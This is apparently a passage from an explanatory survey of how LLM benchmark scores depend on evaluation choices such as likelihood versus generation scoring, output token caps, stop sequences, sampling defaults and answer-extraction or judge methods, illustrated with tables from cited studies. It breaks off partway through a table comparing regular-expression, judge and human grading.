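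Later work found the same problem in newer models. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scoring methods with human readings of replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement on the scale used here. Likelihood scoring reached 94.1 when the prompt demanded a fixed answer format and 74.7 when the models could reply freely. The average free-reply scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, hardly show this lower agreement. They were 58.3 with likelihood scoring and 59.7 with a model trained to extract answers from the text.

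### Starting the reply for the model

Evaluators can make the first position the right one by writing the beginning of the reply themselves, which is called prefilling. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the model's turn and then compared the letters. They tested eight instruction-tuned models on 14 benchmarks. These are some of the MMLU scores:

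| Model | Letters at first token | With an added instruction | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |

Prefilling raised the MMLU scores of all eight models. Gemma-2-9B gained 38 points on MMLU, and its score on the science benchmark SciQ rose from 31.8 to 98.3. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead achieved most of Gemma-2-9B's gains but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's MMLU score by 7 points.

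Six of the eight models gained only 1.8 to 7.3 points on average across the benchmarks, because their first tokens were already mostly letters. Prefilling can also lower scores, as it did for Gemma-7B, which fell from 77.5 to 64.3 on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions. A prefilled score measures how a model answers when someone else has started its reply, which is a reasonable test of knowledge but a poor guide to what a user would see.

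### Which mode gives higher scores

In the results so far, reading the text has mostly given the higher score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same on every multiple-choice benchmark it tested, averaged over its models, and describes the loss from likelihood scoring as severe. But the audit by Berriche and colleagues shows that the direction can reverse. They scored eight models with downloadable weights in both modes on RedSage-Bench and on MMLU-CS, the 100 computer-security questions in MMLU:

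| Model | RedSage-Bench, generation | RedSage-Bench, likelihood | MMLU-CS, generation | MMLU-CS, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7 | 86.6 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 85.9 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0 | 73.8 | 66.0 | 83.0 |
| Foundation-Sec | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
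| RedSage-Qwen3 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 40.9 points higher by likelihood than by generation, while Qwen3.6 scores 26.7 points higher by generation. For the other six models the gap is at most 5.2 points, and the median over all eight is 2.8. The gap is usually small, but an evaluator can't know in advance which models will have a large one.

Qwen3.6 also does better with a different scoring method on each benchmark. It scores much higher by generation on RedSage-Bench and 23 points higher by likelihood on MMLU-CS. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so its scores are noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to produce a 23-point gap. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a correction worked out for a model on one benchmark to its scores on another.

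Gemma-4's score of 45.7 probably reflects problems with its output more than its knowledge of security. The score came from matching its replies against a regular expression, a text-search pattern, and the same model produced empty, repetitive or malformed text on several of the other benchmarks. Likelihood scoring avoids this failure because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

The two modes can also fail on the same model. GPT-OSS scored 25.5 and 26.7 on RedSage-Bench, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, yet it got 86.4% under greedy decoding on CyberMetric, another security benchmark in the audit. Agreement between the modes is therefore weak evidence that either score is right. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither mode is preferable in general, since each measures a different interaction between model and evaluator.

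These individual upsets may average out over many models. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, ran 95 models on ten multiple-choice datasets. In a preliminary comparison on 51 of the models, scores from likelihoods with the options in the prompt improved with model size in the same way as scores from written answers. Scores did not improve in the same way with a different likelihood method, in which another model turned each option into a plain statement, the tested model was shown one statement at a time, and the statement with the highest probability per token was taken as its answer.

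Accuracy on the plain statements rose only slowly with model size and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Accuracy on written answers was lower than on the statements for many small models but far higher for large ones. Bondielli and colleagues think that training improves a model's ability to choose among listed options more than it improves the underlying probabilities. Another possibility is that the statements, which a model wrote, keep some of the wording effects found in all scoring of full texts. The researchers checked a 1% sample of the statements and acknowledge that such effects may remain.

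### Which mode is more stable

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematics, argues for likelihood scoring. This method needs no answer extraction, and because it involves no random sampling, repeated runs should give nearly the same score.

The paper also argues that likelihood scoring reduces the influence of option order and wording, but the evidence is mixed. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues shuffled the options repeatedly and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer. For Llama2-7B, the entropy was 1.04 when the answer was taken from the first-token probabilities and 0.68 when it was taken from the written text. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral-7B, whose replies usually start with the option letter, both were 0.52.

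In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 1,800 MMLU questions and varied one sentence of the system prompt, which told the model that it was, for example, a woman or a migrant. The scores varied more under generation than under likelihood scoring, with average standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.013 respectively.

The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues changed the order of the options, and their largest gaps came from models whose first token was usually something other than a letter. Sorokovikova and colleagues kept the order fixed, told the model to reply with only the letter, and generated answers with a small amount of random sampling, which adds noise. Likelihood scoring is probably steady only when the letters hold most of the probability.

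### Closed models and models that reason

Companies differ in how much of their models' probabilities they reveal. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, and the answer letters were consistently among them. Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not provide comparable access. Berriche and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of their comparison of the two modes because they also lacked this access.

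Some evaluators use both modes in one table. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores open models by likelihood and closed ones by generation. Any gap between the two groups therefore includes the effect of the scoring mode, which can be tens of points in either direction, as the results on RedSage-Bench show.

Likelihood scoring also gives the model no chance to work anything out, which matters most for questions that need calculation. In the free-reply setting, Molfese and colleagues measured an average of 43.1 on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU-Redux with likelihood scoring, and 47.2 when the models reasoned step by step first and an extraction model extracted their answers. On the humanities subjects, the averages were 54.7 and 55.0. The tested models were small, and the extraction model still made mistakes on long replies, so the true benefit of reasoning could be larger.

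An evaluator could let the model write its reasoning and then compare the likelihoods of the answer letters after a fixed phrase such as "The answer is". This keeps the answer as easy to read off as in ordinary likelihood scoring, but the result then depends on the decoding method and the limit on output length, as it does for any generated answer.

Asking for a bare letter doesn't ensure that models answer under the same conditions either. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) asked for only a letter, and the models run locally wrote 1.0 to 1.2 tokens per question. OpenAI's API reported hidden reasoning by GPT-6 Astra on 46.1% of the questions, and about three quarters of the model's output tokens were reasoning. GPT-6 Astra got 96.2% right where no reasoning was reported and 64.1% where it was. The most likely explanation is that it reasons when a question is hard, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning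 lowered its accuracy. But its score includes answers it reasoned through first, which the local models had no room to do in about one token.

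## Output limits, stop sequences and sampling

In generation scoring, the scorer receives only the text the model wrote before generation stopped. If generation stops before the model finishes its working, the extraction rule finds no answer or picks up a number from an intermediate step. A model that can solve nearly every question in a benchmark can therefore score close to zero.

A model ends its reply by producing an end-of-sequence token, which marks the reply as complete, but the generation cap or a stop sequence can end it sooner. Evaluators often set both without knowing how long the model's replies will be or what they will look like.

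### The generation cap

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions with seven different caps and kept the prompts, greedy decoding and scoring rule the same. The truncation rate is the percentage of replies that reached the cap:

| Cap (tokens) | Score | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
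| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

With a cap of 8 tokens, the model got one question right. Its score rose by 87 points as the cap increased from 128 to 512 tokens and changed little outside that range. Replies averaged about 290 tokens when the cap was high enough, so a cap of 128 cut off almost all of them and a cap of 512 cut off very few.

A reply that reaches the cap can still be marked correct. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the replies finished, but the score was 51.55%. Even if every finished reply was right, more than a tenth of the questions must have been marked correct from replies that hit the cap. In those replies, the model had probably already stated the answer and kept writing, or the extraction rule happened to find the right number in the working. The truncation rate is therefore a warning sign, but an evaluator can't correct the score by adding the rate to it.

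In a second sweep, raising the cap beyond 1,024 tokens did not improve the score, which was 93.25% at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, seven final answers changed, none from wrong to right. The average reply grew by only 2.9 tokens, because a model that stops by itself doesn't use the extra tokens. Raising a lower cap did help. On a sample of 512 questions, an increase from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

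Very low caps also occur by accident. Verma ran the model with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its documentation gives a default cap of 16 tokens, so an evaluator who doesn't set a cap could get a score like the 1.36% in the table.

A cap that worked in one evaluation may be too low in another, even for the same model and benchmark. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) also ran Qwen3-8B on the whole GSM8K test set with greedy decoding. With thinking mode off and a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5%, 36 points above Verma's score at that cap. Its replies were much shorter than in Verma's evaluation, averaging 152 tokens at a cap of 512 compared with 286. The prompts probably explain the difference in length, although neither work tested this.

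### Why reasoning models lose the most

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its answer, and the output cap usually covers both. When Verma turned thinking mode on with a cap of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 in every reply and left none for the answer. The score was 8.4%.

Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off at different output caps. At a cap of 256 tokens, it scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with it on. At 512 tokens, the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. Thinking mode caught up only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens per question, compared with 153 with thinking off.

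They split the score into the contributions of finished and unfinished replies:

Acc(b) = F(b) · c + (1 − F(b)) · t

Here b is the cap, F(b) is the share of replies that finish within it, c is the accuracy of the finished replies, and t is the accuracy of the truncated ones. With a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the thinking replies finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the truncated replies, 31.8% were right. The formula gives 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9, which matches the measured score.

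The formula is true by definition, so the match proves nothing about the model, but the formula does show how much of a low score comes from truncation. The 99.0% is not a reliable estimate of the score the model would get without an output limit. Easy questions tend to need less reasoning, so the replies that finish within the limit are probably the ones the model was most likely to get right.

The 31.8% also depends on the extraction rule. When a reply broke off, Nie and colleagues' program looked for marked answers and, if it found none, took the last number in the text. This can mark unfinished replies correct, which may be why their thinking score at 256 tokens was higher than Verma's.

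A low output cap can make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. With thinking on and a 512-token cap, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4%, while the older and smaller Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%. The larger model wrote longer reasoning, and only 0.7% of its thinking replies finished within the cap. With thinking off, it scored 95.5% against 93.1% for Qwen3-8B.

Other papers have found similar losses at higher caps and on other models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the score of Phi-4-reasoning, which averaged about 6,066 tokens per answer, fell from 72.23% to 53.48% under a cap of 1,024 tokens. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.4% across several benchmarks with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and 31.94% with a cap of 2,048, which cut off 93.3% of its replies. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that truncated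 reasoning can also be less accurate than no reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2, limited to half its token budget, was right 17% of the time when it reasoned and 53% when it answered without explicit reasoning.

### When a higher cap doesn't help

Some replies would hit almost any cap. *GLOBE* (2026) ran a Gemma model on GSM8K with a budget of 8,192 tokens, eight times the level at which Verma's scores stopped rising. The model used up the budget on 471 of the 1,319 questions and got all of them wrong. Of the 737 replies that finished naturally, 728 were right. (A separate early-stopping rule ended the other 111.)

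Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, measured how much a far higher cap helps. They ran recent models five times on each of 100 hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, with a cap of 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Terra never reached the cap, while Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 150 of 500 runs. Raising the cap to 250,000 tokens lifted Qwen3.8-27B's score from 66.8% to 70.0%, but 124 runs still reached the cap.

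In eight of those runs, the model used all 250,000 tokens without producing any code, and in one it repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. It is fair to count these as the model's failures, since a user would have received no program either. But many of the other truncated runs already contained a complete solution, which the model kept re-checking.

A high truncation rate can mean that the output cap is too low or that the model fails to stop when it should. Raising the cap helps distinguish these causes. If the score rises and the truncation rate falls, the old cap was too low. If the extra tokens are mostly repetition, the problem is the model's failure to stop.

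An evaluator who saves the output of a run with a high token cap can get the score for any lower cap by cutting the replies short and re-scoring them, because a reply under a low cap is the beginning of the reply under a higher one. Gao and colleagues got Qwen3.8-27B's score at 128,000 tokens by cutting the 250,000-token runs back to that length. Raising the cap requires generating the replies again.

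Deliberately testing models under a tight cap can also make sense. Nie and colleagues point out that companies running models limit output because each extra token adds cost and delay. Someone who can use only 512 tokens per question has good reason to compare models at 512 tokens. The score then measures performance within that limit, and presenting it as the share of problems the model can solve is misleading.

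### Stop sequences that fire too early

Stop sequences are used mainly with base models, which often add an invented question after their answer. Stopping at "Question:" removes that question, but a stop sequence also cuts off a normal answer that contains it.

On GSM8K, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used a version of the LM Evaluation Harness that stopped generation at "Question:", "Question" or a bare colon. A user's post, *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, gives an example from a problem about average typing speed. The model worked out the missing speed and wrote that it would add the three speeds and divide by 3, followed by a colon. Generation stopped there, just before the sum and the correct answer of 52, so the scorer marked the question wrong.

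How much a model's score fell depended on how often it wrote colons. According to ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, removing the colon from the list of stop sequences raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8% to 90.9% and Smaug-Llama-3-70B from 67.8% to 88.9%. The gap between the two models shrank from 18 points to 2. The post came from Abacus AI, which makes the Smaug models and so had an interest in the change, but the truncated answers are easy to verify.

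The leaderboard's maintainers already knew about the fault. They had frozen the harness so that every model ran in the same set-up, and they lacked the computing power to re-run more than 6,000 models. They also argued that the overall ranking should be fair, since the frozen set-up helped models on some tasks and hurt them on others. That argument is weak for GSM8K, because the same colon rule lowers one model's score by 5 points and another's by 21.

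When Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard, it acknowledged in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that using a colon as a stop sequence had unfairly lowered the scores of many verbose models. Some models, mostly from the company 01-ai, had scored 0 on GSM8K and then did decently on the hardest questions from MATH. Using a full stop as a stop sequence caused a similar problem on DROP.

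Berriche and colleagues found an even larger loss in their cybersecurity audit. RedSage-Bench's released program stops at the first newline, which makes sense if the reply is a single letter. But Qwen3.6 wrote a newline inside its opening block of reasoning, so the program returned empty text and the model scored 0.0% on all five of the benchmark's tasks. Its average score rose to 85.9% after Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough room to finish reasoning, and stripped out the reasoning before extraction. None of the other nine models had this problem.

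Sometimes the stop sequence that runs isn't the one the evaluator intended. In the LM Evaluation Harness, writing `\n` in single quotes produces a literal backslash followed by the letter n instead of a newline, according to EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*. Generation then doesn't stop at a newline, and the model may continue past its answer. Version 0.4.0 of the harness also had a bug that sometimes cut replies off too early, according to EleutherAI's *Releases* page.

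### A limit the provider rejected

SecEval, another benchmark in the audit, allows five output tokens, which is enough for an answer of a few letters. But Microsoft's Azure service, through which Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned an error message instead of an answer.

The evaluation program saved the error messages as if they were replies and searched them for the letters A to D. It sometimes found a matching letter by accident, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A score of exactly zero might have made someone check the outputs, but 0.3% looks like a real result.

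### Greedy decoding where the paper specified sampling

The paper on CyberMetric, a benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions, specifies sampling with a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.9 and top-k of 50. The released script sets none of these values, so it used the inference software's default, greedy decoding. When Berriche and colleagues ran both versions, Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with sampling.

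The prompt ended with an instruction about the answer format, and under greedy decoding the model often continued writing instructions instead of answering. Sampling let it take a less probable opening, which was often an answer in the required format, so it scored higher in the second run without knowing any more about security. Its result changed on 274 questions, for a net gain of 200, so sampling must have turned 237 wrong answers into right ones and 37 right answers into wrong ones.

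Primus-Nemotron gained 11.4 points from sampling, while the other eight models' scores changed by at most 3 points. Neither setting is generally better, and several models that followed the format scored slightly lower under sampling. The 40-point gap comes from a model that often gave no answer.

The effect of a missing setting can also depend on the software. An empty temperature field gave greedy decoding in CyberMetric's case, but vLLM's documentation lists a default temperature of 1.0. The same script could therefore produce a greedy score with one piece of software and a sampled score with another.

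Sampling also makes a single run less reliable. Even at a low temperature of 0.2, Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's score had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs of the same 100 problems, while GPT-5.6-Terra's was below 1 point. A 3-point lead in one sampled run of a benchmark that size may be luck, so a sampled score should be reported with the number of runs and the spread between them.

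### Finding the cause of a low score

Verma recommends reporting every generated score with the output cap, the distribution of reply lengths (the median and high percentiles), the truncation rate, and the reason generation stopped. Reasoning models need separate token counts for the reasoning and the answer where the output format allows it.

An evaluator needs all four because the truncation rate misses some of the worst failures. A reply that ends at a stop sequence never reaches the cap. On RedSage-Bench, the truncation rate for Qwen3.6 would have looked normal even though the model scored zero. An evaluator could have seen from the stop reason that a newline had ended the replies, and from the lengths that the replies were empty. For GPT-5.4 on SecEval, there was no stop reason because nothing had been generated.

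Verma suggests setting aside some questions and raising the cap on them until the truncation rate is near zero and the score stops improving. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first ran each model with a generous cap, such as 32,000 tokens, and then set the final cap near the length of the longest reply. The cap this method gives can differ widely between benchmarks, since Qwen3-4B's longest replies were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

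Models need different output caps, but an evaluator can compare them under a single cap high enough for the most verbose one, since models that stop earlier won't use the extra tokens. The main drawback is the extra compute used by models that fall into repetition, which vLLM can reduce with an option that detects repeated patterns and ends the reply early.

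## Reading the answer out of the text

After the model finishes its reply, a program has to find the final answer in the text and check whether it matches the reference answer. Mistakes at this stage can cut a model's score by more than half.

### Extraction, normalisation and equivalence

The program works in three steps. Extraction finds the answer in the text, text normalisation puts it in a standard form, as with the $18.00 in the honey question, and equivalence checking decides whether the result means the same as the reference. The simplest check, exact match, accepts only an identical string. A checker for mathematics can instead convert both answers into expressions and compare their values, so that 0.5 matches 1/2.

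Suppose the reference is 1/2 and the model writes "3 of the 6 faces are even, so the chance is 50%." A rule that takes the first number extracts 3. A rule that takes the last number extracts 50%, but if normalisation then strips the percent sign, the answer becomes 50. If the sign is kept, exact match rejects "50%" because it isn't the string "1/2". Extraction, normalisation and comparison can therefore each cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Later steps can't correct an extraction error, since no equivalence checker will accept 3 as equal to 1/2.

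Mistakes can also raise a score. A wrong rejection marks a correct answer as wrong, and a wrong acceptance marks an incorrect answer as right. Both occur in the following example, which applies three rules to invented replies to the honey question, where the correct answer is 18:

- The marker rule accepts only a number that follows four hash signs.
- The last-number rule takes the last number in the reply.
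- The phrase rule takes the number after "answer is". If the reply doesn't contain that phrase, it takes the number after the first equals sign, and if there is no equals sign either, it takes the last number.

| Reply | Correct? | Marker rule | Last-number rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "12 × 4 = 48 and 48 − 30 = 18. `#### 18`" | yes | 18 | 18 | 48 |
| B: "The answer is 18 dollars, 30 less than the 48 it took." | yes | nothing | 48 | 18 |
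| C: "The stall keeps 48 dollars. Paying 30 for the pitch would leave 18." | no | nothing | 18 | 18 |

The true score is 2 out of 3. The marker rule gives 1 out of 3 because it finds nothing in reply B. The last-number rule wrongly rejects B and accepts C, while the phrase rule wrongly rejects A and accepts C. Both give the true score, even though each misjudges two of the three replies. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a rule works, and an evaluator has to read individual replies to find out.

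### Three scores from one set of outputs

Verma applied three rules of this kind to real outputs. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, under greedy decoding with a cap of 512 tokens, and Verma then scored the saved text under each rule:

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37 |
| Number after four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87 |
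| Loose phrase rule | 720 | 54.59 |

The scores span 35.78 points, entirely because of extraction, since the text was identical each time. The marker rule missed replies in which the final value wasn't at the marker. Some replies continued after the marker or gave the final value later, and the last-number rule recovered enough of these to gain 33 correct answers overall. The loose rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign in a closing position, and used the last number if it found none of them. In some replies it picked up an intermediate result from the working.

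Verma didn't label the replies by hand, so the true score is unknown. The last-number rule probably comes closest of the three, because a model that gets a GSM8K problem wrong is unlikely to end its reply with exactly the right number. But the rule would do badly on a model that often adds a remark containing another number after its answer, as in reply B.

Verma's sweep of output caps included a run with the same model, questions and cap, which scored 92.04%, higher than any of the three scores here. Repeated sweeps differed by only one question, so the prompt or the scoring rule probably differed between the two experiments. Verma recommends publishing the exact scoring rule, including how it handles commas, signs, decimals, units, percentages, missing answers and replies with several candidate answers.

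### Answers that are expressions

Some MATH answers are intervals or matrices, which are harder to compare than GSM8K's numbers. The second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. Models had to give their answer in a closing sentence that began "Final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct." The scoring program extracted the answer from that sentence, converted it into a symbolic expression with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and compared it with the reference answer.

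Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at each of these stages and the replacement of the old program with a new checker, Math-Verify. These are some of its examples:

| Stage | Text or comparison | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | nothing | 1/9 |
| Extraction | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | nothing | 5 |
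| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | nothing | both intervals |
| Conversion | 100% | nothing | 1 |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |

The extraction failures occurred when models didn't use the required sentence. In the conversion failures, the program extracted the right text but couldn't convert it into mathematics, or converted only part of it, as with the equation that became 0. In the comparison failures, it converted both answers correctly but didn't identify them as equivalent.

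Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models on the leaderboard in February 2025. On average, a model solved 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), probably because answers there are often sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points on these topics. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because those models usually put their answers inside LaTeX's `\boxed` command, and the old program couldn't extract them.

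A higher score doesn't prove that the new checker is better, because a checker that is too lenient also raises scores. Treating 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 is lenient, and a problem that asks for an exact value might need a stricter check. But the old program's failures in the table are plain misreadings. Qwen's leaderboard scores were also much lower than its developers had reported, which was separate evidence of a fault and led Hugging Face to investigate.

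The corrected leaderboard doesn't seem to have lasted. A comment under the post says it is no longer an active project.

Math-Verify also can't help if a separate extraction rule fails before it runs. *BERT-as-a-Judge* tested 36 models with an instruction to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. A regular expression then extracted the answer, and on mathematics Math-Verify compared it with the reference. The paper measured how many points each model lost relative to labels from a large language model, Nemotron-Super, and split the loss into replies where extraction failed and replies where the comparison failed afterwards. These are the losses on mathematics, averaged over five benchmarks:

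| Model | Total loss | From extraction | From comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 15.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 10.8 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

Llama-3 70B broke the required format in more than 60% of its replies, so a better equivalence checker would barely raise its score. Gemma-3 27B mostly followed the format and lost its points when the checker compared its answers with the reference answers.

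### Finding a letter

Multiple-choice answers look easier, since the program only has to find a letter. The official program for RedSage-Bench computes three metrics on the same output and doesn't say which one is the benchmark's score. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the reference. Prefix match only requires the reply to begin with it, and the third metric uses a regular expression to search for the letter. Berriche and colleagues compared them on the same saved replies:

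| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged scores 0.3% with exact match and 80.0% without it, because it often gives the correct letter first and then continues in prose, which exact match rejects. Exact match also lowers RedSage-Qwen3's score by 75 points, even though the model and the benchmark come from the same paper.

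The GPT-OSS row probably shows wrong acceptances. Almost none of its replies begin with the right letter, yet the regular expression gives it 25.5%, about what random letters would score on four-option questions. The pattern may have matched stray letters in text that stated no answer.

This risk is much greater with letters than with numbers. If a program reads an arbitrary letter from a share r of the replies, a model with true accuracy a scores about (1 − r) · a + r · 25%. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 69% if the program misread a fifth of its replies this way, and 64% if the program found no answer in those replies and counted them as wrong. Random misreading lowers a good model's score less than failed extraction does, and it can raise the score of a very weak model, so it is harder to notice.

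When the program misreads a reply, the letter it records is often one the model copied from the question. On one task in SECURE, a cybersecurity benchmark in the audit, Primus-Merged answered 950 of 1,072 questions with an explanation or a copy of the options instead of a choice. One question asks in which incident attackers used a rogue controller to set off emergency systems. The reply began with a list of the options, the first being "A) Maroochy Water Breach", so the program recorded A, the first letter it found. The correct answer was B, the 2017 Dallas siren incident.

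Primus-Merged scored 48 points below the other models on SECURE. This was not a controlled comparison, so part of the gap may come from weaker knowledge rather than failed answer extraction. SECURE was published without an extraction program, and Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct one, so other evaluators may not have had the same extraction problem.

Even a careful rule can pick the wrong letter. Berriche and colleagues printed the code of an extractor that tries several patterns in turn, each time searching from the end of the reply. It looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter, then a line containing only a letter, then a line that starts with a letter from A to D, and finally a free-standing letter anywhere. The line-start pattern skips a letter followed by a closing bracket, which avoids the mistake on the siren question. But as printed, it checks only the first two characters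 of the line, so a line that starts with "Because" counts as answer B. The final pattern converts each line to capitals before searching, so the article "a" counts as answer A.

A score can also depend on where in the reply the program looks for the answer. In another task in the audit, the model must give a CVSS vector, a coded string describing the severity of a software vulnerability. The prompt in CTI-Bench, one of the audited benchmarks, calls for the vector on the last line, but its program accepts the last vector anywhere in the reply. AthenaBench, another benchmark with the same task, reads only the last line.

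Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same CTI-Bench outputs. The results differed in 30.4% of the replies from which at least one rule extracted a vector. This rate was 0% for GPT-5.4 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In one reply, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then wrote about an unrelated course unit, so the last-line rule extracted nothing.

### Language models as extractors

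An evaluator can also use a language model to extract the answers from the replies. The model receives the question, the options and the reply, and returns the letter of the option chosen in the reply. A program then compares that letter with the reference answer.

Molfese and colleagues tested two such models from the xFinder family, one with 8 billion parameters (xFinder-Llama) and one with 500 million (xFinder-Qwen). Four people read 1,000 replies to MMLU-Redux questions and recorded each answer, or "no valid answer" where the reply didn't settle on one. The table gives each method's agreement with these readings as Cohen's kappa. The last row gives the agreement between the human readers themselves:

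| Method | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

When the prompt dictates a format or shows solved examples, regular expressions do as well, or nearly as well, as the extractor models. The extractor models are clearly better when the tested model reasons step by step, but they also fall furthest behind the human readers there. The regular expressions found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step replies, and in 11.3% of those on science and mathematics. Average accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 57.6% when regular expressions extracted the answers and 60.3% when xFinder did.

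Most disagreements between xFinder and the human readers involved replies that the readers marked as having no valid answer. In one reply, the model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then answered "B. Africa", although Europe was option A. Molfese and colleagues built a test set of 1,000 replies with this kind of contradiction and 1,000 that give several answers. xFinder-Llama flagged 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers, and xFinder-Qwen flagged less than 1% of each.

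These figures overstate the problem for ordinary evaluation, because the researchers designed the replies to cause trouble. It is also debatable whether the figurines reply is invalid, since an evaluator could reasonably treat "B. Africa" as the answer and mark it wrong, as many graders of human exams would.

A more serious fault is that an extractor may answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that chose no option, so it should always have returned "no valid answer". Depending on the dataset and the wording, xFinder-Llama returned a letter for 5.8% to 67.6% of them, and 68% to 90% of those letters were correct. The extractor must have used its own knowledge to choose them, and in a real evaluation the correct ones would have counted toward the tested model's score.

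xFinder-Qwen behaved differently. With one wording it returned a letter for 96.9% of the MMLU-Redux replies, but only 23.1% of those letters were correct, which is no better than guessing.

### Language models as judges

Unlike an extractor, a judge model also receives the reference answer and returns a verdict, so it handles extraction, normalisation and equivalence checking together.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares judges with regular expressions and with human readings. Three models answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, after a prompt that asked them to finish with "the answer is X". A person then checked all 1,200 replies, and three judge models graded them, with their verdicts averaged. These are the scores on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

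| Benchmark and model | Regular expression | Judges | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
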